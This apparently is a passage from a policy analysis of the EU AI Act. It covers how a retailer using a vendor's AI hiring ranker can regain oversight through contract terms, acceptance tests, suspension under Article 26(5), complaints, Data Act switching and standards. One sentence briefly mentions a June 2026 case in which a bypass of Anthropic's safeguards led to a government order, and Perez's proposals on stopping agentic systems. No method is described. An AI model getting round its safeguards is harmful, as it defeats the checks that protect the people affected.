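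The retailer's risk of becoming a provider also depends on what it builds. A simple rule that sends very short CVs to a recruiter doesn't change the product and probably isn't an AI system. If the retailer asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank the 9,500 rejected applications, the retailer gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose and becomes a provider. CERRE is less sure whether this applies when recruiters use a chatbot to summarise CVs but rank the applicants themselves. Data Protection Report advises deployers to adopt policies, and ideally technical controls, that stop staff from accidentally making their employer a provider.

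A layer that changes the product's own ranking, as the corrections in *Fairness Theatre* changed predictions, is harder to judge. The retailer would not change the vendor's software, but it would change the accuracy and fairness of the results that the vendor had assessed. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a vendor's separate modules would be assessed as a single system, so an authority might also assess the product and the layer together.

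A retailer that becomes a provider by modifying the product gains some of the access it lacked as a deployer. Under Article 25 as amended in 2026, the vendor must cooperate with the new provider and, where relevant, supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. A vendor can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one, but that exception makes little sense for a hiring product that is already high-risk. Modifying the product just to get this access would still be unwise, because the retailer would become legally responsible for a system that runs on someone else's server.

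### Which oversight abilities these checks restore

Outside checks help with monitoring more than with the other abilities that Article 14 requires. The retailer can use its own copies of the applications and a test vacancy to estimate how many suitable people the product hides, find some of the product's biases and notice when its behaviour changes. Judging applications before seeing the ranking also helps recruiters resist automation bias.

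The checks help less with interpreting individual results. If the shoe-shop applicant agrees, the retailer could submit her CV to a test vacancy in both layouts and compare where each version ranks. A large difference would suggest that she lost the place because of the layout, but it wouldn't prove what happened in the original ranking, because the vendor may have been using a different model then. The checks also can't recover missing confidence scores or logs, so the retailer still won't know which results had low confidence scores.

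Outside checks give recruiters no way to override or stop the product. If the retailer controls its own interview list, it can invite the 13 suitable applicants from the sample to interview. There are probably about 400 more among the remaining 9,200 applications, but to find them all, recruiters would have to read every application, which would take 460 hours.

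## Obtaining access through purchasing and contracts

Only the vendor can add a restore button or release confidence scores, and the retailer is most likely to get them if it negotiates for them before signing a contract. The contract can require them even for an older product that the AI Act exempts.

### Why vendors withhold access

Recruiters need their own applicants' scores, not the vendor's formula. The vendor's methods may be all that distinguishes it from its rivals. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study of public purchasing in the United States, quotes a vendor who would not disclose its methods because "that's our edge". A rival posing as a customer could submit thousands of CVs and train a copy of the ranking model on the scores, but the vendor can limit bulk submissions and forbid copying. If the retailer has a question about the formula,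 such as whether it penalises career breaks, an independent expert could inspect it confidentially and report only the answer.

Applicants might exploit what they learn about the scoring. If it became known that the software gives ten points for the phrase "stock control", CV-writing services would add it to every CV and the score would mean much less. This is a strong argument against publishing the weights, but a weaker one against showing recruiters the score and reasons in each case, especially if the product reveals them only after applications close.

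New controls also create security risks. Someone who steals a recruiter's password could use the restore button to shortlist a friend, and a downloadable log puts thousands of people's details in one file. The vendor can reduce these risks with named accounts, two-step login and exports that refer to CVs without including them. Recruiters don't need to know about unfixed security flaws. Schnurr (2026) suggests that suppliers could share such details with a regulator or a trusted third party instead. That paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, was written for the think tank CERRE and covers what suppliers should tell the makers of high-risk systems.

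The vendor also needs to protect other customers' data. One server may hold applications to hundreds of employers, so the vendor cannot give the retailer its whole log, but it can export the retailer's own cases. If the product compares each applicant with people who applied to other employers, the vendor can show where the applicant falls in that group without identifying anyone else in it.

Answering customers' questions costs money. Schnurr warns that suppliers with many customers could receive a large number of broad or speculative requests, which would delay their answers to legitimate ones. If 400 customers each send a questionnaire that takes 20 hours to complete, the vendor needs 8,000 hours, or nearly five full-time staff for a year. It can avoid most of that work by publishing standard documentation marked with the version it describes. The vendor also needs to build a score display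 or a log export only once for all customers. An override that connects to each customer's calendar and staff database takes extra work for every connection, so the vendor can fairly ask the retailer to pay part of the cost.

The hardest objection to answer is that the vendor doesn't have the information. Kuehnert and colleagues found that vendors who build on models such as GPT-4 often cannot say what data the model's maker trained it on, even when a public body asks. No contract with the retailer can make a vendor disclose what it doesn't know. But the vendor can record the text it sends to the model, the answer it receives and the version it requests, and pass on any documentation it gets from the model's maker.

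The vendor can also press its own supplier for information under the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires. The AI Act Service Desk's text, as amended in 2026, expressly applies this duty to companies that supply AI models. Schnurr argues that the parties cannot waive the duty and that each company should get information from its direct supplier and pass it down the chain. Schnurr would also let suppliers avoid the duty by clearly ruling out high-risk uses, but Article 25(4) contains no such exception. Article 25(4) gives the retailer no right to information from the model's maker, so the retailer should ask whether the maker's terms allow the model to be used in hiring.

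### What vendors disclose when buyers ask

Kuehnert and colleagues studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, created it to help public bodies judge the AI they buy, and more than 300 public-sector organisations use it. The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies, and collected 39 completed forms. Two researchers scored the forms from 1 to 3 for how much they disclosed, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

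Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms earning the top score. Twenty-two forms earned the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one forms lacked performance results, though 18 of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a figure. One vendor instead reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which doesn't show whether the reports are right.

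Another vendor wrote that it managed algorithmic bias through mandatory human review. If a hiring vendor gave that answer, the retailer should ask what the product lets reviewers see, because the vendor may be relying on recruiters to catch bias that its product hides from them.

Many vendors treated the form as marketing, partly because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. They also worried that competitors could obtain their answers through freedom of information requests. A private retailer can offer confidentiality, so it might get fuller answers. It should still test those answers, since the scores measured how much vendors disclosed, not whether their disclosures were true. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form to start a conversation and adding audits, trials or system tests.

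In interviews for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), city employees told many more stories about uncooperative vendors than about helpful ones. These vendors failed to provide basic information, amend their contract terms or make changes that the city had requested to reduce risk. Some added AI to products that cities were already using under contract, which left no new purchase to negotiate. In some cities, the employees who reviewed AI could not influence the final decision to buy.

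A small retailer probably has even less bargaining power than a city, so it may do better to choose a product that already has a restore button than to ask a vendor to build one. It can also join other small buyers in asking for the same terms, and insist that new AI features be off by default. If the high-risk rules cover the product, Article 14 already requires an override, so the retailer shouldn't have to make concessions to get one.

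### The EU's model clauses

Public bodies in the EU can base their contracts on the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which turn many of the Act's requirements into promises from a supplier to its customer. The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission calls them a working document that does not reflect its official position. Private companies can also use them. *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes them as rapidly becoming a source of best practice for private contracts.

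The clauses apply to any product the buyer describes in an annex, even software that does not legally count as AI. A retailer that bought a 2025 design exempt from the Act could therefore use them to demand much of what the Act would otherwise have required.

The clause on human oversight repeats the five abilities in Article 14(4). It also appears to require the supplier to build suitable measures into the product before delivery, whereas the Act lets a provider leave some measures to the deployer. An optional sentence commits the supplier to the specific measures in Annex F, but that annex contains only an instruction to describe them.

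Real-time access to logs is optional as well. Without that option, the supplier must keep the logs under its control until the contract ends and then hand them over, which is too late to help a recruiter correct a rejection. The buyer can demand information earlier if needed to check the supplier's compliance with the clauses.

The audit terms are stronger and let the buyer audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, interview its staff and visit its premises. If the audit finds a breach, the supplier must fix it by a reasonable deadline. The buyer pays the auditor. It normally also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its time, but not if the audit finds a breach. The supplier cannot suspend its obligations because of a dispute over the fee.

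Another optional clause requires the supplier to provide the information needed to explain a particular output, and lets the buyer pass it on to the person affected. A further option extends this to the source code and the data used to develop the system. The retailer could offer to drop its request for the source code in return for the explanations, because its recruiters would have little use for the code.

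In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells, who studies public procurement, calls the clauses "primarily an empty regulatory shell" because the annexes leave the real requirements to the buyer. Sanchez-Graells argues that very few buyers have the skill to fill them in, that those few hardly need a template, and that the rest would end up accepting whatever suits the vendor. This criticism is most convincing for accuracy, where few buyers know what level to demand. Oversight is easier to specify. For example, a retailer doesn't need a data scientist to require that recruiters be able to open and restore any rejected application, or to check that they can.

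The template leaves three other gaps that matter to the retailer:

- Delivery happens when the supplier tells the buyer that the system meets the agreed conditions and is ready for use. The buyer doesn't have to confirm it.
- The supplier must update its documentation after a substantial modification, but no clause requires it to warn the buyer before a smaller change, such as one that shifts scores by half a point.
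- The supplier covers third-party claims about intellectual property, data protection "or equivalent rights". A rejected applicant's discrimination claim may not qualify.

### One vendor's published terms

The software company Unless publishes standard AI Act terms, which give an idea of what a customer can get without negotiating. The terms, *EU AI Act compliance* (June 2026), let customers review, override or disable AI outputs. Customers can see their own logs on a dashboard, or on reasonable request if the logs are not there. The company also promises to provide the documentation they reasonably need as deployers and to tell them about serious incidents without undue delay.

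These terms offer far more than the retailer has now, but they would still leave problems for a hiring product. They don't define "override", so a correction might change only what appears on the vendor's screen. The terms also let Unless replace the underlying AI model at its discretion, as long as this doesn't "materially reduce" compliance or service quality. They don't require it to give notice, so a customer might not know when to repeat its tests.

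A customer planning a high-risk use must tell the vendor, Unless, in advance, and the company may then impose extra conditions. An employer that plans to use the product for hiring should therefore say so before it signs, while it can still choose another vendor. The company also promises to cooperate with authorities, subject to the contract's confidentiality rules. The retailer would want an exception that lets it give authorities any document they ask for.

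### Terms to ask for

The retailer could ask its vendor for the following terms. The deadlines and numbers are examples to negotiate.

| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Visible outputs | Recruiters can open every application, including rejected ones, and see its score, rank, confidence score, main reasons and the text the software extracted. |
| Flags | The retailer can set the confidence threshold and add its own rules, such as sending any two-page CV with fewer than 100 extracted words to a recruiter. |
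| Override | A recruiter's correction reaches every connected system within 15 minutes and survives later rankings. The product warns the recruiter if a system does not accept it. |
| Logs | The retailer can download the records of its own applicants at any time in a common file format, including the system version and cut-off for each ranking. |
| Changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice before changing the ranking model, the language model beneath it or any oversight setting. For urgent security repairs, it gives notice the same day. |
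| Testing | The retailer may run test vacancies with invented applicants, at no extra charge, before launch and after every change. |
| Regulators | The vendor answers questions from an authority within five working days, and the retailer may give the authority any document it requests. |
| Indemnity | The vendor pays for losses, including discrimination claims, to the extent that its product or a broken promise caused them. |
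| Exit | The retailer may leave without penalty if a promised control stops working, and receives its applications, logs and settings in a usable format. |

The exit term would add to any right to switch suppliers that the retailer has by law.

A small buyer that can get only one or two of these terms should start with access to rejected applications and a working override. With both, recruiters can correct mistakes even if the vendor refuses the other terms. Without them, an indemnity would compensate the retailer for errors but would not help its recruiters prevent them.

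### Three acceptance tests

These terms are easier to enforce if the contract includes tests with clear results. It should say that delivery takes place when the product passes them, and that the retailer withholds part of the first year's fee until then.

All three tests can use one test vacancy with 600 invented CVs. The product lists the top 500 and rejects 100. The retailer gives the invented applicants email addresses it controls, so it can see which messages they receive. It also connects the product to test copies of its calendar and staff database.

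- **Visible outputs.** Recruiters use their ordinary accounts to open all 100 rejected applications. Each must show the original CV, the extracted text, the score and the rank. The product passes only if all 100 do, because a missing application is a fault and not a matter of chance.
- **Flags.** Thirty of the CVs have two columns, like the shoe-shop applicant's. For at least 27 of them, the software must either extract the full work history or send the CV to a recruiter. It may send no more than 57 of the other 570, or 10%, to the queue. Without that limit, the vendor could pass by flagging everyone.
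- **Override.** A recruiter restores 10 rejected applicants. Within 15 minutes, the email service, calendar and staff database must all treat them as shortlisted, and they must remain so after the product ranks everyone again the next day. The retailer then disconnects the calendar and restores an eleventh applicant. The product must warn the recruiter that the calendar did not receive the correction.

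The second test allows three failures because no software reads every CV correctly, so a good product could fail by bad luck and a poor one could pass. Suppose a product handles each two-column CV correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it handles at least 27 of 30 correctly is the sum of the chances of exactly 27, 28, 29 and 30 successes:

P(pass) = Σ C(30, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)³⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 27 to 30

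Here C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k CVs from 30. A product that handles 95% of such CVs correctly would pass this part of the test about 94% of the time, and one that handles 80% correctly would pass about 12% of the time. If the retailer thinks 12% is too high, it can use more CVs.

The vendor shouldn't see the test CVs in advance, because it could adjust the product to handle only those 30. The retailer should write new CVs when it repeats the test after an update.

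### Sharing costs without transferring the duty

A contract binds the retailer and the vendor, but not the market surveillance authority. If the authority asks how the retailer assigned oversight, the retailer can't rely on a clause making the vendor responsible for it. For the same reason, a vendor can't avoid Article 14 by writing that oversight is the customer's responsibility. The Act lets contracts reallocate a provider's obligations after rebranding, but Article 26 has no similar provision for the deployer's duties.

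The two companies can agree on who pays when something goes wrong. Suppose an update breaks the override and recruiters have to read all 9,500 rejected applications, which takes 475 hours. At €30 an hour, that costs €14,250. The contract can require the vendor to pay this and to reimburse any compensation the retailer owes applicants because of the fault.

Fines are harder to recover from the vendor because national law may prevent a company from passing on a fine for its own misconduct, much as Colorado restricts indemnities for discrimination. Even where the law allows an indemnity, a vendor with an annual turnover of €20 million could not reimburse the retailer for an €80 million fine, the maximum under the GDPR in the earlier example. The retailer should therefore check the vendor's finances and insurance before relying on the indemnity.

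Compensation also comes too late for most applicants. If the override fails on Monday and the retailer fills its vacancies on Wednesday, a payment from the vendor a year later won't get anyone an interview. The contract should let the retailer stop the ranking immediately, keep receiving applications and withhold payment until the override passes its test again.

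## Suspending use, complaining to regulators and changing the rules

If the vendor refuses these terms, the retailer can stop using the product, complain to a market surveillance authority, or keep using it and have staff check more by hand. The AI Act removes that choice once the retailer has reason to think the product may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

### When a deployer must suspend use

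The European Commission's text of Article 26(5) requires a deployer to act when it has "reason to consider" that using a system as instructed may result in the system presenting a risk. The deployer must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. It doesn't have to prove harm or know the cause. The duty also seems to depend on what information the deployer has, so a manager probably couldn't avoid it by leaving a worrying report unread.

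The European Commission's *Article 79* refers to Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general EU law on market surveillance, for the meaning of risk. Under that law, a product presents a risk if it could harm protected interests more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose or in foreseeable use. Article 79 covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The AI Act defines risk itself as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Springlex's *Article 79*, an unofficial annotated copy, inserts that definition into the article.

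Whether a missing control meets this test depends on what could happen without it. Suppose a hospital's software sends insulin doses to a pump and nurses cannot stop a dose. One wrong dose could kill a patient within hours, so the hospital has reason to suspend use on the first day, before any error occurs.

The case of the retailer whose software has no restore button is less clear. If the software misreads 140 CVs because of a layout unrelated to who the applicants are, the result is unfair and wasteful but not obviously a breach of fundamental rights. But if many of those CVs come from blind applicants who use a template designed for screen readers, the retailer is probably excluding people because of a disability, with no way to restore their applications, and would have to suspend use.

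The better reading is that a missing button does not establish a risk by itself, but reduces the other evidence a deployer needs. Article 79 treats risk and compliance as separate questions, since an authority that suspects a risk then evaluates whether the system complies. There is still a decent argument that the missing button should be enough to establish a risk, because Article 14 describes oversight as a way to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights, and a product without it lacks a safeguard that lawmakers thought every high-risk system needed. Under the better reading, a deployer of the insulin software needs almost no other evidence, while a deployer of a ranking tool needs some sign that the errors fall on a protected group or do serious harm.

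In the earlier example, the share of foreign-educated applicants who reached the list fell from 5% to 2% in a month, or from 100 people to 40. This drop is very unlikely to be chance, though February's applicants may have been weaker. The retailer could hold that month's rejections while recruiters spend five hours reading 100 of the applications missing from the list. A few days of checking is presumably not "undue delay", but several weeks would be.

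### How to stop and when to restart

Article 26(5) doesn't specify how long a suspension lasts, which records to keep or who may end it. This is a common gap. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

The retailer therefore needs its own rules. Before it closes its account, it should save the shortlist, its settings and its correspondence with the vendor, because the vendor may delete them. It could resume use only after the vendor has explained the fault and the product has passed a new test. It would then start with a single vacancy, and recruiters would read every application. Perez describes a similar staged return in the Anthropic case of June 2026, in which the company restored access to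 its models after training a classifier to block the bypass that had prompted the government's order.

Suspension protects only future applicants. The retailer would still have to reconsider the people whom the product had already rejected.

### Complaining about the vendor

A deployer can complain even when it has no duty to suspend use. Article 85 lets any natural or legal person complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to consider that someone has infringed the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, confirms that companies as well as individuals can use this right. The retailer could therefore report a missing override without showing harm.

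The right to complain is fairly weak. *Article 85*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires authorities to take complaints into account and handle them under their own procedures, but it sets no deadline and doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. A rejected applicant has a stronger right under the GDPR, because she can go to court if the data protection authority fails to tell her within three months how her complaint is progressing.

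The authority can obtain much more from the vendor than the retailer can. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists powers to monitor systems remotely, to obtain documentation, data sets and source code, to require corrections and to impose penalties. The Act allows access to source code only if the authority needs it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. The authority must protect confidential information, so the retailer may never see what the authority finds.

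If the authority has sufficient reason to suspect a risk, it must evaluate the system, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. If it identifies a risk to fundamental rights, it must also involve the bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality authority. If it finds a breach, it must order the responsible company to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which cannot exceed 15 working days and may be shorter under sector-specific law. The company must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU, so one retailer's complaint could lead to a restore button for all the vendor's customers.

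The 15 days begin only after the authority finds a breach, and Article 79 sets no time limit for the evaluation. A retailer that fills its vacancies in three weeks therefore cannot expect a complaint to help its current applicants. A vendor that can't rebuild its product in time might withdraw it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall can disable the product for existing customers, including the one that complained.

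None of this helps before December 2027, when the high-risk rules begin to apply to hiring products, or with an older product that remains exempt. Until then, a complaint about a hiring product would have to rely on data protection or discrimination law.

### What a complaint reveals about the deployer

To explain the problem, the retailer would have to tell the authority that the product rejected 9,500 people whom no recruiter could see. A data protection authority or an employment court would also be interested in this. The GDPR's maximum fines are higher than those for breaching the AI Act's oversight duties.

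An evaluation under Article 79 covers all the Act's obligations, so the authority may examine the retailer as well as the vendor. It could ask who oversaw the product, what training they had, and whether the retailer told applicants that it was using a high-risk system, as Article 26(11) requires. Deployers must cooperate with such inquiries. If the retailer's emails show that recruiters found a pattern of discrimination in March and the retailer kept using the product until September, its complaint would document its own breach of Article 26(5).

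The retailer can reduce this exposure by correcting its own failings before it complains, but it can't delay a notice that Article 26(5) requires in order to do so. If a control is missing but there is no sign of risk, the retailer could ask a trade association to complain, since Article 85 doesn't require the complainant to use the product. The authority would probably still want evidence from a customer.

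Staying silent isn't necessarily safer for the retailer, because a rejected applicant or a trade union can also complain, and the retailer would then have to explain why it hadn't done so itself.

### What stopping costs

The cost of stopping depends mainly on how much work returns to staff and what happens to people while they wait.

| Deployer | Work after stopping (invented figures) | Main harm from stopping |
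|---|---|---|
| Small employer with 200 applications | 10 hours of reading, at 3 minutes each | A few days' delay and a subscription it has already paid for |
| Hospital with 300 patients and no sepsis alerts | 25 extra nursing hours per eight-hour shift, for one five-minute check of each patient | Late treatment if the checks miss someone |
| Public agency with 2,000 benefit claims a week | About 667 hours a week, at 20 minutes each | Claimants wait for money they need for food or rent |

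The small employer can stop using its AI system most easily. To do the same, the hospital needs about three more nurses on every shift, and should have them in place before it switches the alerts off. The agency would need about 18 full-time staff, and it cannot turn claimants away the way an employer can close a vacancy.

The agency might do better to keep the product and check only the outputs that could harm claimants. If the product marks 600 of the 2,000 claims for refusal, staff can read those in 200 hours a week and accept the approvals without review. Some wrongful approvals would go uncorrected, which would cost the agency money but do the claimants no immediate harm.

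Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, provides some evidence that such checks are worthwhile. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports results from WISeR, a six-state pilot in which vendors' AI helps decide whether Medicare will approve a treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and review by clinicians raised the figure to 84%. For every 100 requests, reviewers approved 22 of the 38 that the AI had not. Some of those reversals may have been wrong, but an agency that accepted the AI's answer would have left all 22 unapproved.

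The agency can limit its checks to refusals as long as it has no duty to suspend use of the system. Once it has that duty, those checks are no longer enough, and Article 26(5) contains no exception for cost. A hospital has a stronger argument against suspension if its patients would be in more danger without the alerts. The test is whether the risk is more than "reasonable and acceptable", so the hospital can argue that an imperfect alert, backed by regular checks, poses no more risk than that.

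### Carrying on or refusing the product

A deployer that keeps using the product can point out that the alternative is usually hurried staff rather than ideal oversight. The retailer's ranking finds far more suitable people than a random selection would. If the retailer stopped using it and couldn't spare 500 hours for reading, recruiters might read the first few hundred applications and ignore the rest. A paying customer may also have more influence over the vendor than a former one.

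But if the deployer keeps paying, the vendor has little reason to change, and the product gets harder to drop as staff lose the habit of working without it. More manual review also doesn't help if it covers only the 500 applications the product already shows.

Whether the deployer can examine cases itself should usually decide whether it tightens its review or stops using the product. The benefits agency holds the claim files, so its staff can examine any refusal. A retailer that collects applications through its own site can do the same for a sample. If applicants apply only through the vendor and the vendor won't release their applications, the retailer cannot meaningfully tighten its review and should decline the product or stop using it.

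### Switching vendors under the Data Act

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, has given customers of cloud services a right to switch supplier. These services normally include software run on a vendor's servers. The vendor can require at most two months' notice, must then normally complete the transfer within 30 days, and must give the customer at least another 30 days to retrieve data. From 12 January 2027 the vendor may not charge for the switch, although it may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for some custom-made services and smaller suppliers under older contracts, so customers with such contracts may need to check which rules apply.

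The customer can take its "exportable data", which covers the inputs and outputs generated by its use of the service, and related metadata. The CVs are inputs, and the scores and ranks look like outputs, so the retailer has a good claim to those too.

However, the definition excludes the vendor's trade secrets. A vendor could argue that 10,000 scores, each matched to its CV, would let a rival copy its model. Under the Data Act, such exclusions must not impede or delay the switch, but that condition gives the retailer little help in getting the scores, because a new vendor can rank applicants without them.

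The right also comes too late for everyday oversight, because a customer exercises it when leaving the vendor. The retailer could use it to obtain the 9,500 applications and reread them, but not to get a restore button while still using the product.

If a hospital's equipment is a connected product, such as a networked insulin pump, the Data Act also lets the hospital obtain the data that the device generates during use. The manufacturer can insist on confidentiality measures for trade secrets, and may refuse access only in exceptional cases, where it can show that serious economic damage is highly likely. The Act's preamble excludes information that proprietary algorithms infer from the data, so a hospital could probably get the pump's glucose readings but not its estimate of a patient's risk.

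### European standards on human oversight

Rules that required vendors to build access into their products would spare each deployer these disputes. Article 14 already requires this in general terms, and a technical standard could specify the details. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting one, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still unfinished in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service.

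A useful standard would contain requirements that a buyer could test, for example that a reviewer can open every case on which the system has produced an output. But one text has to suit insulin pumps, exam software and hiring tools, so the drafters may settle for telling vendors to document their oversight measures, which a vendor could do without adding a single control. A weak standard could leave deployers worse off, because the product of a vendor that followed it would be presumed to comply with the law.

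### The Commission's planned guidelines

In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission promised to issue several sets of guidelines in 2026, including sets on the requirements for high-risk systems, the obligations of providers and deployers, and responsibilities along the AI value chain, meaning the companies that supply, build and use a system. No draft of any of these three appears to have come out by early December.

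The classification guidelines suggest how long the others might take. They were originally due in February 2026, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. If the Commission adopts them at the end of the year, more than seven months will have passed since the May draft. At that pace, the Commission would have to publish draft guidelines on deployers' duties by about April 2027 to finalize them before the rules apply to hiring products.

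They could settle some practical questions, such as whether "authority" in Article 26(2) includes the technical power to reverse an output, and when a missing control gives a deployer reason to suspend use. But they won't be binding, and they can't give deployers a right to logs that the Act doesn't provide.

### Giving deployers the evidence

Perez argues that a law on stopping AI must settle what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts. A closed product leaves the retailer without enough evidence to justify stopping it, even if the retailer has the authority to do so. To address such gaps, Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence needed to justify a stop. Perez also proposes a duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agentic system at every point where someone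 could halt it.

The same reasoning supports giving deployers the vendor's validation documents, which record how the vendor tested its product, on whom and with what results. A deployer is entitled to the summary in the instructions for use, while authorities can demand the full technical documentation. The retailer might learn from the test results that the vendor had never tested the product on two-column CVs, and could then send all such CVs to a recruiter from the start.

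Vendors would object that the documents reveal trade secrets and weaknesses that applicants could exploit. They might also write less candidly if customers were going to read the documents, much as vendors treated the AI FactSheet as marketing. Good results elsewhere may not carry over to a new site, as the different alert thresholds for Epic's sepsis model showed. A small employer is unlikely to have anyone who can judge a long validation report. An independent evaluator could meet most of these objections by reading the report in confidence and publishing a short list of what the vendor did and didn't test.

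### The American rule on health-record software

The United States has tried making disclosure a condition of selling a certified product. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, runs a certification programme for health-record software. Vendors can choose whether to certify their products, but hospitals rely on certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reports that certified products support care at more than 96% of US hospitals.

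Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. They include the tool's developer, funder, intended use, known risks, training data and performance. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), vendors had to describe these attributes in plain language and make them available through a direct display, a drill-down menu or a link. A hospital could therefore get this information without negotiating for it.

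On 26 October 2026, ONC released a new rule, HTI-5, that removes both the model card requirement and a related duty to manage the tools' risks. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Congress's audit office. ONC had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria but dropped 14, Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It removed the model card even though, as Nonalgorithmic notes, a large majority of the comments opposed doing so.

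ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. It also said in its proposal that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a source attribute.

The California Department of Justice (2026) disputed this in a letter opposing the repeal. Its inquiry into health algorithms, begun in 2022, found that many hospitals relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were unbiased and generally knew little about how the vendors had built them. It also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The survey is weak evidence that anyone used the cards, because people can value information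 they never read.

Nonalgorithmic answers ONC better by arguing that the main readers of the cards were the hospital teams that buy and supervise AI. A team might read a card once before buying a tool and again after an update, so few views at the bedside show little about the card's value. Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, and the nondiscrimination rule will be the only federal rule that still covers them.

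Even at full strength, the American rule required only a general description of a tool. It didn't require the vendor to explain an individual score or provide an override, both of which the retailer needs. The rule's link to certification is a more useful precedent, because a vendor that withheld the information risked losing its certificate and, as a result, many of its customers.

The EU similarly requires every high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment before sale, but vendors of hiring products carry out that assessment themselves. Lawmakers could require an outside body to confirm that reviewers can open and reverse any rejection. This would make products more expensive and updates slower, and there may not be enough qualified assessors. Delays in getting assessors in place have already helped to postpone the high-risk rules.
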